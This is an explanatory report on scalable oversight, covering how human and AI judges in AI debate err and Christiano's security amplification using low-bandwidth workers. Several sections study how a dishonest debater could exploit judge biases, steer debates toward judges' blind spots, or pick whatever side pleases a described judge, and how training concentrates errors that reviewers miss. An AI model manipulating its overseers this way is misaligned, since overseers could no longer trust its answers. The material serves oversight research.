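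Irving and colleagues proposed using a model to stand in for human judges. Arnesen and colleagues' judge comes closest to this, because it learned from people's decisions in earlier debates. Debaters trained against such a model could exploit both its own errors and those it copied from people. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters were similar kinds of model, and that a human judge facing a far more capable system might fail in different ways.

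The researchers could also check the answers to these tasks with a computer or a reference text, so they knew when judges went wrong. Debate, however, is meant for questions that can't be checked this way. Kenton and colleagues expect that it is much harder to tell a plausible but mistaken argument from a sound one on matters of judgement than in mathematics.

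## Which judging errors does the opposing debater leave uncorrected?

The judges in those training experiments were AI models, but human judges make systematic errors too. A debater rewarded for winning would learn to exploit whichever errors helped it win. An opponent can protect the judge from some of these errors but has no effective reply to others.

### What an opponent can put right

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a patient probably has a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The patient has tested positive on a test that detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. One debater claims that the disease is therefore 95% likely, which many people would believe. The other replies that if 1,000 people took the test, one would be ill and about 50 healthy people would also test positive, so the patient's chance of being ill is only about 2%. A judge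 who follows the count will change her mind, and the debater who relied on her mistake will lose.

The correction works because the error is in a particular statement and the judge can see that the reply is right. If she can't follow the count, she may side with whichever debater sounds more like a doctor, and the honest debater may lose despite having made the decisive point.

The gpt-oss-20B judge in Elasky and colleagues' study did less of its own checking when it had a critic, and it also made little use of the critic's corrections. Adding the critic left 92% of the judge's verdicts unchanged. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic only gave this judge another source to defer to.

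A judge can also err without hearing a false statement. She may favour the longer speech, the more technical vocabulary or the side she heard first. An opponent can warn her about this, but the warning uses words he needs for his evidence, and copying the tactic may be easier. If both debaters fill a third of every speech with technical phrases, neither gains an advantage, but the judge gets a third less evidence. An honest debater who refuses to copy the tactic is at a disadvantage, so training would teach it to both sides.

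### Detective stories with a known culprit

Gefei Liu and colleagues, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used four detective stories to measure how far four such tricks move human judges. In one story, a high-school quarterback vanishes the day before a big game because his mother, who thinks football is dangerous, has locked him in a room at home. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. In the quarterback story, that suspect was the boy himself, who might have staged his disappearance.

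The judges had not read the story. They read six speeches, three from each side. Each debater first presented selected facts, then argued its case, and then replied to the other side. The debaters could interpret the evidence but not invent any.

For each story, the researchers produced one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones, which makes 68 debates in all. In each manipulated debate, an AI model rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit one of four biases:

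- **Anchoring** is the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one hears first. The rewritten speeches changed where facts from earlier in the debate appeared in the argument.
- **Overlooked fallacies** are errors in reasoning that a reader fails to notice. In the quarterback story, a debater might claim that either the boy hid himself or a stranger overpowered a 240-pound athlete, which leaves out the mother.
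- **Jargon** is technical or legal-sounding language that adds nothing to the argument.
- **Length** can make an argument seem better. The longer speeches also contained an additional supporting reason.

Half of the manipulations helped the side with the true answer and half helped the side with the false one, so the researchers could separate the effect of a manipulation from the effect of being right.

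They recruited 400 people to judge one debate each, and excluded 31 who failed a comprehension check or read implausibly fast. Participants earned $4.50, plus $0.50 if they named the real culprit. Among the remaining 369, the manipulations moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side (points) | 95% confidence interval |
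|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Overlooked fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect, because only about 70 to 80 people saw each one. The differences between the four could easily be due to chance. Part of the effect of length may be reasonable, since the longer speeches gave the judge one more reason to agree.

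An average shift of 8.6 points would matter in training. A debater that would otherwise win half its debates could use one of these tricks to win almost 59% of them, on either side of any question.

The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and moved none of them the other way, and they regenerated any that failed. The result therefore applies to manipulations that had already worked on an AI judge, and unscreened jargon or padding might have less effect. A debater in training would go through a similar but much longer selection, so the screened debates are a better guide to training than a random sample of bad rhetoric would be.

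A more serious limitation is that the researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches and left the opponent's as they were in the ordinary debate. If a debater added a false dilemma, the opponent's rebuttal answered the original argument and did not mention the fallacy. The experiment therefore shows how far these tricks move a judge when the opponent ignores them. An alert opponent might recover much of the loss from a fallacy by naming and explaining it, but probably less of the loss from length or anchoring.

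Most participants did not notice the manipulation. When asked after the verdict, 30% correctly identified the manipulated side and 11% identified the type of manipulation. The 88 people who identified the side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, or people who had voted against a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

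### Speaking first and speaking last

The judges in Gefei Liu and colleagues' experiment were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. So they chose the first speaker about 60% of the time, whether that speaker was right or wrong.

The difference may come from the stories rather than the speaking order. The debater accusing the real culprit spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, and the culprits in the first two may have looked guiltier. The gap is too large to be chance if each participant is counted separately, but four stories are too few to tell which explanation is right. Using both speaking orders for every story would have separated them.

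An AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, showed the opposite preference. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four language models debate 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. In one format, the second debater saw the first one's latest argument before replying, and so had the last word. In five of the six pairings of models, the second debater won significantly more than half of the 290 debates.

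The second speaker also had the last word in the detective debates, so speaking last doesn't by itself determine whom a judge favours. The two experiments used different judges, questions and debaters, and the judges' preference in either one could change with the debate format.

An opponent can do little about a judge's bias from speaking order, but the rules of the debate can be designed to offset it. If the debaters write each round of speeches simultaneously, neither can respond to what the other says in that round, so researchers can show the two speeches in either order. An AI judge can decide the same debate twice, once in each order. A person would remember the first reading, so half of a group of human judges would have to read each order. Individual verdicts would still contain the bias, but it would no longer favour one answer on average.

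### Trust in the AI system

A judge may also accept an AI system's answer because the system is usually right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied this outside debate. In the study, 106 freelancers in Britain answered two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and then did their own research online. Half also received questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its claims.

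Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing the research, even when the answers were wrong. The suggested questions produced no overall advantage. People who start out believing an answer tend to look for evidence that supports it, so an hour of searching can make them more confident in a wrong answer.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On general knowledge questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and those who had not talked to it did best. This suggests that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

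That strategy can look like successful oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-option questions and the model is right 75% of the time. If she guesses on the rest, she gets 70% right. If she accepts the model's answers to the rest instead, she gets 85% right, which is better than either she or the model would do alone. But she has caught none of the model's errors on the 60% of questions where she needed help. If the questions become so hard that she knows none of the answers, her accuracy falls to 75%, the same as the model's without oversight.

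Debate with assigned sides removes part of this problem. When two copies of one model defend opposite answers, the judge can't choose between them just by trusting the model. She still can if she knows which answer the model gave before the debate, as she would when a critic attacks a solution that the model proposed.

Recchia and colleagues tried a very short form of debate in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5. People who talked to the model were right 69% of the time. Those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, not clearly different from the model's own 75%. The researchers did not test debates with several rounds, so their results provide little evidence about whether an opponent's replies would overcome confirmation bias.

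### What the debaters believe

The proposal assumes that a debater with the true answer will try to correct a false one and will do it well. Carro and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when debaters already have a view on the question. They asked each model for its view on every question five times, then again in different words, and kept only the questions that every model answered consistently. All four models were more persuasive when they defended a view they had expressed.

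Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is hard. But the advantage goes to the debater arguing for what it believes, and that belief may be false. If both debaters are copies of a model that holds a false belief, the one assigned the true answer has to argue against its own view, while its opponent argues sincerely. The debater with the true answer would therefore be weakest on the questions where the model is mistaken. The experiment could not test this directly, because its questions had no agreed answers.

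When GPT-5 compared single arguments instead of whole debates, it usually preferred those that went against the model's stated view, and found them clearer and more relevant. Yet these arguments won less often in debates. A judge who adds up clarity scores for each speech might therefore choose a different winner from one who reads the whole exchange.

Carro and colleagues also let the models choose a side after describing a judge whose character conflicted with the models' stated view. The models often switched to the side this judge would probably favour, but rarely switched when given no description. If both debaters may defend the same answer, both might choose a falsehood the judge already believes, and nobody would argue against it. Assigning sides prevents this but requires one debater to defend a false answer.

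### Steering a debate towards a blind spot

The manipulations in the detective debates changed how a debater presented its case, but a skilled debater could also choose what the debate is about. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that if judges make systematic errors, debaters can steer the discussion towards their blind spots. Carro and colleagues (2026) report that Voudouris and two co-authors later showed in theory that such errors could let a dishonest debater win.

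The danger is easiest to see in recursive debate, because the human judges only the last small question. Suppose that in each of five rounds the debaters split a claim into ten subclaims and pursue one. The debate could then end on any of 100,000 questions. If the judge is right about 99% of them, she is wrong about 1,000.

A dishonest debater can try to steer the debate to one of those 1,000 questions, which a random choice would reach only once in 100 debates. If Alice is defending a false answer, she can try to split it so that the false part is something the judge wrongly believes. If Alice is honest, a dishonest Bob can challenge a true subclaim that he expects the judge to reject. The honest debater may foresee this and still be unable to win once the debate reaches that question, because the judge's answer there is final.

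A test of the judge's average accuracy would miss this risk. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, an AISI post, distinguishes the questions people are normally asked from the questions trained debaters would ask them. A judge might be right about nearly all the normal questions but wrong about most of the debaters' questions. The post also outlines a protocol that tolerates a limited fraction of human errors, but the guarantee depends on which set of questions is used to measure that fraction.

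Researchers could collect the questions that trained debaters reach and test judges on those. A commenter on the post objected that many of these questions would have no known answer to compare with the judge's. The reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise could sometimes supply a better answer. Comparing judges with these teams would reveal mistakes that come from haste or ignorance, but would miss any that the larger team shares.

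Training can also concentrate errors where people don't look. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems that do safety research are trained on human approval, so their remaining mistakes tend to be the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Suppose a system makes 50 obvious mistakes and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 80% of the obvious mistakes and 20% of the subtle ones, or half of the total. If training removes the mistakes they caught, 10 obvious and 40 subtle ones remain, and the reviewers would catch only 32% of these. After another round of training, they would catch 24% of the remaining mistakes. The system makes fewer mistakes each time, but a larger share of them gets past the reviewers. A good opponent could slow this down by pointing out subtle mistakes, as long as the judge accepts the corrections.

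Steering of human judges remains a theoretical problem, since no known experiment has trained debaters against them. AISI's researchers nevertheless treat human error as a main obstacle. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision, and UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda calls for ways to design around it.

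### Juries

Voudouris proposes replacing the single judge with a jury as a partial remedy. This helps if the jurors make different mistakes. If nine jurors are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 73% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, no more often than a single juror.

Real juries would probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose jurors share a blind spot that affects half of all debates. Each juror is right 80% of the time on the unaffected half and 40% on the affected half, and their errors are otherwise independent. Each juror's average accuracy is still 60%, but the jury now behaves very differently.

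| Number of jurors | No shared blind spot | Blind spot in half of debates | Blind spot in every debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| 9 | 73% | 62% | 27% |
| 25 | 85% | 58% | 15% |

With a blind spot in half of the debates, nine jurors do hardly better than one, and 25 do worse. The larger jury is almost always right about the unaffected debates but more reliably wrong about the others. If debaters learn to steer every debate into the blind spot (last column), each added juror makes the verdict worse, which is what Voudouris means when he warns that a jury can amplify a shared bias.

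Correlation between errors reduces the number of votes that really count. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how much the error of a panel's vote varies. It implies that K judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ (rho) are worth about

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2. Their majority was right 72% of the time, although the researchers' model of independent judges predicted about 94%. On 319 items all nine judges agreed, and on 9% of those they were all wrong. The shared difficulty of the items explained only a small part of the gap.

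The best panel of three in *SLMJury* was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. The panel's judges were among the strongest in the study, and they shared most of their mistakes. Neither study used human judges or a debate in the sense used here, so the figures can't be applied to a human jury. People differ in education and experience more than language models trained on similar text do, but they also share many biases. If nearly everyone gives longer speeches too much credit, a more varied jury won't correct that bias.

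In the experiment by Carro and colleagues (2026), voting added little to what the debate had achieved, even though the debaters had not trained against the voters. A debater rewarded for persuading a jury of nine would learn tricks that work on five or more jurors rather than on only one.

### Checklists, training and attention to evidence

Gefei Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing from courts and debating competitions: a judge could fill in a checklist before the verdict, or score each side on its evidence, logic and replies. They did not test either idea on their participants. They used a scoring scheme from competitive debating only to have an AI model check the quality of the debates beforehand.

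They report that such procedures have made courtroom judges' decisions more consistent with one another. Consistent decisions can still be inaccurate. A checklist that covers the right things should remove careless mistakes, but one that omits a bias could lead every judge to make the same mistake. That would also weaken a jury, which depends on its members making different mistakes.

Another option is to train judges. In the detective experiment, all participants judged a practice debate and immediately learned whether they were right, but the manipulations still influenced them. The experiment can't show whether the practice helped, because nobody skipped it. One debate is also very little practice compared with what a professional overseer might get.

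Directing judges towards evidence has some indirect support. Among the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. In the quarterback story, the mother says her son left his packed lunch on the kitchen counter, but it is in his locker at school. A judge who notices this can tell that she lied, however well the other side argues.

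The participants chose what to concentrate on, so the difference may reflect which of them were careful readers. It may also be specific to detective stories, where writers plant physical clues for the reader to find. In the closest experimental test, by Recchia and colleagues, suggested questions pointed people towards checkable claims but did not help overall. Those suggestions came from the same model that had given the answer, whereas in a debate the opponent has a reason to point to the evidence that matters. Tools for verifying quotations, which also direct attention to evidence, improved an AI judge's accuracy in debates about a hidden text.

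Developers could also discard verdicts that judges are unsure of. Carro and colleagues (2026) found that people tended to be right more often when they were more confident after a debate. Of all the human verdicts analyzed, 61% were correct, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of verdicts were that confident, and a quarter of those were still wrong. Training a debater on only these verdicts would reward it for making judges confident as well as for persuading them.

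Word limits and swapping the order of the speeches have the best record so far, at least with AI judges, but each targets a bias that researchers had already noticed. A forum post, *Can we trust the judge?*, suggests using methods from cognitive science to look for unknown biases. It builds on a proposal to train one debater to attack while the other stays fixed, so that the attacker finds flaws a human judge would miss. The same setup could be used to find weaknesses in the judge. If the attacker had to defend false answers to questions with known solutions, every debate it won would point to an error that the honest debater had failed to correct. The post's proposal is untested, and the search would require many human verdicts.

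## How are small inputs meant to protect amplification workers, and what do they give up?

Adding jurors can't remove an error they all share, such as being misled by an argument that works on everyone who reads it. Christiano's proposal for amplification, which he calls security amplification, is meant to keep any worker from seeing such an argument whole. The workers split each question until every part is simpler than the simplest attack. The drawback is that a worker who reads very little can use only a fraction of what she knows.

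### Questions too small to contain an attack

A cooperative person can fail by chance. Christiano supposes that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Several copies of him working together could cope, because they are unlikely to all feel it on the same day. But the group is no safer than one person against an argument that corrupts every copy who reads it, unless some of the copies don't read it.

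Suppose we can measure the complexity of a question, and workers can keep splitting any question until each part has a complexity of at most k<sub>0</sub>. Let k<sub>A</sub> be the complexity of the simplest attack that would corrupt one person. If k<sub>0</sub> is lower than k<sub>A</sub>, a text that would corrupt one reader reaches the group as harmless fragments, so an attacker would need something more complex to corrupt the group. A group built out of such groups should be even harder to attack.

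Small inputs require workers to handle long texts without reading them. In Christiano's scheme, a message can refer to other messages without showing their contents. A worker who asks for facts about humans, age and the ocean might get back "One fact is {A}", where A stands for the statement that young people can't swim in the ocean. She can send {A} to a colleague with a question about it, without opening it herself.

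Christiano himself lists several gaps in the argument. Someone has to find a way of splitting questions and a good measure of complexity, then show that every question above the basic level splits into simpler ones and that all the basic ones are safe. Even then, a group of cooperative workers might do something harmful together.

### Measuring the complexity of a question

Christiano imagines asking a well-meaning person to pick a question at random. She might type random letters, ask about something in her own life, or flip coins to choose a topic. Half of the time she uses a different method: she picks a random question, works out how she would answer it, and then picks one of the subquestions that came up. Let µ(Q) be the probability that she ends up with question Q. The complexity of Q is

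k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

The logarithms are to base 2, so complexity is measured in bits, as selection among drafts was. A question she would pick once in a trillion tries has a complexity of about 40 bits. Someone would have to try about a trillion random questions to find a 40-bit attack.

Now take a question Q and one of its subquestions, Q′. Other questions may lead to Q′ as well. Christiano's example is "when did [a] happen?", which could come up when someone asks whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If every question has N subquestions, the person reaches Q′ through one particular parent Q<sub>i</sub> with probability ½ × µ(Q<sub>i</sub>) × 1/N. Adding up all the parents gives

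µ(Q′) ≥ Σ µ(Q<sub>i</sub>) / 2N

The probability may be higher than this, because she could also arrive at Q′ in some other way.

Q′ is simpler than Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The inequality guarantees this when Q makes up less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the parents. In Christiano's example there are 16 subquestions, so the share must be below 1/32. Since 32 is 2<sup>5</sup>, each subquestion must omit about five bits of information about its parent. Someone who saw only the subquestion would have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing its parent.

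For example, suppose Q has a complexity of 40 bits and shares a subquestion with 1,023 other equally likely questions. The 1,024 questions have a total probability of 2<sup>−30</sup>, and dividing it by 32 gives 2<sup>−35</sup>, so the subquestion has a complexity of at most 35 bits. If only eight questions shared it, the upper bound would be 42 bits, which doesn't guarantee that the subquestion is simpler than Q.

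In the contract dispute, "Has the initial period ended?" could come up for thousands of contracts, so it reveals little about this one. A subquestion that quotes all sixty words of clause 14 nearly identifies the contract. It discards hardly any information, so the argument does not guarantee that it is simpler than the question it came from.

Christiano does not think this definition of complexity is the right one and expects someone to find a better one. The derivation shows how splitting questions could make them simpler, but it doesn't prove that workers can keep splitting until they reach safe questions.

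### From 100 million inputs to ten words

Christiano feels fairly safe assuming that 10<sup>8</sup> (100 million) possible inputs contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer. He feels fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10<sup>30</sup>, and doesn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. These numbers are intuitions, but a red team (people hired to look for weaknesses) could test the lower one.

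Christiano estimates that a person who invents a question every thirty seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year. At that rate, ten people would need 50 years to reach 100 million. But he suspects that people who deliberately looked for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does, which would cut the 50 years to between five years and three weeks. He would be surprised if the search found an attack. If it did, he thinks developers could probably train the overseer to resist it.

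In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano gave only the numbers of inputs. William Saunders converted them into amounts of text and other data in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. The table adds the equivalent in bits.

| What the worker sees | 10<sup>8</sup> possible inputs | 10<sup>30</sup> possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 27 bits | 100 bits |
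| Ordinary English | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any sequence of words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any sequence of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Part of an image with 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Ordinary English allows more words because most sequences of ten words make no sense and nobody would write them. At Saunders's rate, each word multiplies the number of possible texts by about six, so the sixty-word clause is one of roughly 10<sup>47</sup> possible texts and a 900-word debate transcript is one of roughly 10<sup>700</sup>. No red team could check more than a tiny fraction of either set.

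The limit therefore applies to the number of possible inputs, and capping the word count alone does not enforce it. Ten words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10<sup>40</sup> sequences, far more than the 10<sup>30</sup> that Christiano considers unsafe, and an attacker has no reason to write ordinary English. To keep the protection, the system would have to reject any input outside an approved set, however short.

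### A worker who could be a lookup table

Because the set of inputs is finite, developers could show the worker every input, record her answers in a lookup table and then replace her with that table. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a huge number of lookup tables could do a task together should also doubt that low-bandwidth workers could.

With 10<sup>8</sup> inputs, such a table would fit on an ordinary computer, and people could inspect entries before the system used them. With 10<sup>30</sup>, it could exist only in theory. Either way, the worker contributes only a fixed response to each input. She can't improve with practice, remember the last question, or notice that something seems wrong with the problem as a whole. Any further intelligence has to come from how the system combines the answers.

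That need not make the system weak. A computer's processor also performs only a small set of simple operations, which programs combine into complicated ones. Christiano hopes that answers to simple questions could form a similar "core" for reasoning, from which a large enough tree could build arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour, but nobody has found such a core. If amplification works, he gives about even odds that it will use a core that people understand rather than a messy one learned from human answers.

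### Translating a sentence that nobody reads

Some human skills can't be split among workers, because people can't explain how they do them. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the proposal, gave translation as an example. Someone who has learned French from thousands of sentences can translate a new one, but only by reading it. She can't state the rules she uses and pass them on to other workers.

Christiano accepts that translation would get worse in his scheme because no translator would see the whole sentence. After enough splitting, the system might have no knowledge of French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary.

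Wei Dai asked how such a system could match the best machine translators of the time, even if its human overseer translated better than those machines did. He could think of only one way, which was for each worker to carry out a tiny part of the machine translator's calculations, like a "human transistor", and ignore everything she knew about what words mean.

Christiano thought that workers could use their knowledge of language. He suggested dividing a sentence in two at every possible place, asking what each half might mean, and then asking which combinations of meanings are plausible. Wei Dai proposed a test sentence with a subtle ambiguity, about undisciplined schoolchildren who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Christiano sketched how the method would reach one reading, but said workers would have to go much deeper to find the other, perhaps searching a large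 database for similar uses of the phrase.

Writing out the whole tree would take exponentially long. There are about 1.8 billion ways to divide a twenty-word sentence in two repeatedly until only single words remain. But the sentence contains only 210 different phrases, so workers could avoid most of the repetition by storing and reusing their answers.

Correcting mistakes is also hard. When a customer rejects a neural network's translation, training adjusts the whole network. In a tree of workers, someone has to find which of an enormous number of small answers caused the mistake. One suggestion was to start from the correct translation and work backwards, asking at each step how the answers below should have differed. Wei Dai replied that a programmer fixing translation software can look at an intermediate result and sense that it's wrong, but a worker who sees only a fragment can't. And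 if the tree relies on linguistics and the linguists are wrong about something, every worker may make the same mistake.

Other tasks may be easier to split than they seem. Saunders quotes Christiano on a game in which two debaters tell a judge what a picture shows. One debater claims that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The claims narrow until they concern a single pixel, the only part of the picture the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could therefore classify images. Three rounds are not much evidence, however, and people don't recognise a cat by describing it pixel by pixel.

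### Reasoning that someone must spell out in advance

People often describe amplification as a way for AI systems to learn from humans how to reason. Saunders thinks this is accurate only for high-bandwidth workers, who can rely on common sense and experience they couldn't put into words. With low-bandwidth workers, people would first have to figure out how to reason explicitly, and the AI system would learn from that.

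Much of the work would therefore come before training, when someone has to decide how to split tasks. A split that seems sensible can be unsafe. Saunders gives the example of dividing "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" The resulting action is optimised for a rough model of the user, which may differ from what the user wants. A high-bandwidth worker might look at the proposed action and object, but a low-bandwidth worker would see too little of it to notice the problem.

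Questions without an agreed method are even harder. If the system needs to judge a philosophical argument, people can't rely on a wise worker to do it, because no worker sees the whole argument. They would have to specify a procedure for doing philosophy in which each worker sees only a small piece. Saunders wrote that he became more nervous about the whole approach once he understood that it relied on low-bandwidth workers.

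Science raises a similar difficulty. A researcher may need a week to absorb what others have found before she can add to it, so if her working life lasts only a week, she achieves nothing. Christiano proposes distributing the theory itself among workers. One could handle "the theory that satisfies both {A} and {B}" while others are responsible for A and for B. He argues that people can pass around anything they can formalise, and that intuition mainly helps them reach the same conclusions faster. For flashes of insight, the tree could search through many candidate ideas and check each one, provided that none of them corrupts the check.

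### Experiments with people

The research organisation Ought tested factored cognition, the idea that people can solve problems in small, self-contained pieces. In its 2018 experiment, described in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans), 103 programmers worked on mathematical puzzles that would take one programmer 20 to 90 minutes to solve alone. Each person worked for ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone new. They started 40 puzzles and solved four, spending 48 hours in total.

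On one puzzle, 41 people took ten-minute turns, and none of them could understand enough of the program in that time to find a single faulty line of code. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

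The experiment limited time but not the amount of text, so its participants were closer to high-bandwidth workers in a hurry. They were also inexperienced, and many puzzles had only a few players. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced relay players are probably less efficient than one person working alone.

Ought (2020) came closer to bounded input in an experiment with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements.

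| What the judges saw | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim with quotations | 65% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| The claim split into subclaims, each with quotations | 69% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Splitting seemed to help judges reject false claims, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones. The researchers chose the cut-off scores after seeing the data, and other cut-offs lowered accuracy on split claims to between 55% and 67%. They could not tell whether adding subclaims improved on quotations alone. People disagreed widely about the same step, so a few unusual answers could change the result.

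Some mistakes came directly from the size of the pieces. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations included the words "kids" and "brats", by which Ebert meant immature adults. The evidence against the claim was spread through a review of some 5,000 characters, and the opposing expert could not fit it into a 200-character quotation (about 35 words, near the upper end of Saunders's range). In another review, one paragraph was positive about the film when read as a whole, but no single sentence in it revealed much about the film's quality.

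### Experiments with language models

Later researchers have used language models as the workers, which allows thousands or millions of steps. The most successful example is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone had failed on puzzles with more than five or six disks.

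Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The call received the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and position. The system repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, and it threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted. If each vote is right with probability p, the errors are independent and an answer needs a lead of k votes, the chance of completing s steps without an error is at least

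(1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>)<sup>−s</sup>

If each vote has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, taking a single vote per step gives practically no chance of completing a million steps correctly. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The system made all the moves correctly.

These workers fit within Christiano's limit. Because the rules and strategy were the same in every call, the correct solution involves only about a million different inputs, well below 10<sup>8</sup>, and a lookup table of that size could replace the model. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, because they wanted to test how well models carry out instructions, not whether they can devise a plan. The experiment shows that tiny inputs can work very well once someone has made the reasoning explicit, but Saunders considers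 that step the hard part.

Workers may also have to decide what to pass on. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when each one sees only the previous one's message. In the main experiment, four calls to the same model worked in sequence on a mathematics problem. The first call read the problem and listed the quantities and the question. The later calls saw either the previous call's message alone or that message and the original problem. The table shows results on 200 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

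| Model | One call solves the whole problem | Four calls, all see the problem | Four calls, later ones see only the last message |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 79.5% | 55.5% | 15.0% |
| gemma-4-12B | 86.5% | 82.0% | 45.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5% | 78.0% | 55.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 71.0% | 65.5% | 55.5% |

Hiding the problem clearly lowered accuracy for 17 of 20 models on these problems and for 16 of 20 on a set of arithmetic word problems. The missing content caused the loss. Accuracy did not recover when Bu and colleagues restored the length and layout of the word problems but blanked out nearly all the words. Restoring half of the words recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, and restoring three-quarters recovered only 15% to 40% of it in the three models tested.

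The results depended heavily on the instructions to the worker who writes the message. In a three-step version, gemma-3-12B lost 36.5 points when its first step was to list the numerical quantities and the question. The loss fell to 7.0 points when Bu and colleagues also told it to include "every relationship stated between them". The next worker can't use a list of numbers without knowing how they are related, but the worker writing the list may not realise this.

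Showing the problem again to the worker who receives a poor summary also recovered much of the loss. Low-bandwidth oversight would forbid this whenever the problem is too long for the approved set. In amplification, a worker can also ask further questions about a text she hasn't read, which these experiments did not allow. The models in this study had at most 24 billion parameters and worked in a fixed order on mathematics. The loss was smaller on the only other kind of task that Bu and colleagues could measure cleanly. Their results therefore show that losing context can substantially reduce performance, but not how much performance a well-designed tree would lose.

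Smaller inputs don't always reduce accuracy. *Bactrainus* (2025) tested a system that answers questions requiring facts from several paragraphs. On a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answers, its final model scored 89.0 when given only selected facts and 87.9 when given whole paragraphs, so removing irrelevant text may have helped slightly. But other parts of the system had to read the paragraphs to select the facts, and they found exactly the right set of sentences only about 66% of the time.

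Splitting a question can also help when a model knows the relevant facts but fails to combine them. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models answered questions that each combined two simpler ones. In up to 18% of cases, they got both parts right but the combined question wrong. An explicit tree would at least give both correct answers to the worker who has to combine them.

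### Competing with less cautious systems

A safe method does little good if developers can build a much more capable system without it. At least one alignment researcher has called low-bandwidth oversight unlikely to be competitive in this sense, and would rather let workers read more but filter out suspicious inputs before workers see them.

Distillation replaces the slow tree with a fast model, but this works only if the model can learn the skills that the tree uses. Wei Dai pointed out that these skills may be harder to learn than the task itself. Neural networks had learned to translate by training on pairs of sentences, but nobody had trained one to analyse grammar and meaning step by step well enough to translate that way. Christiano agreed that amplification can't reach a skill through another skill that the model can't learn.

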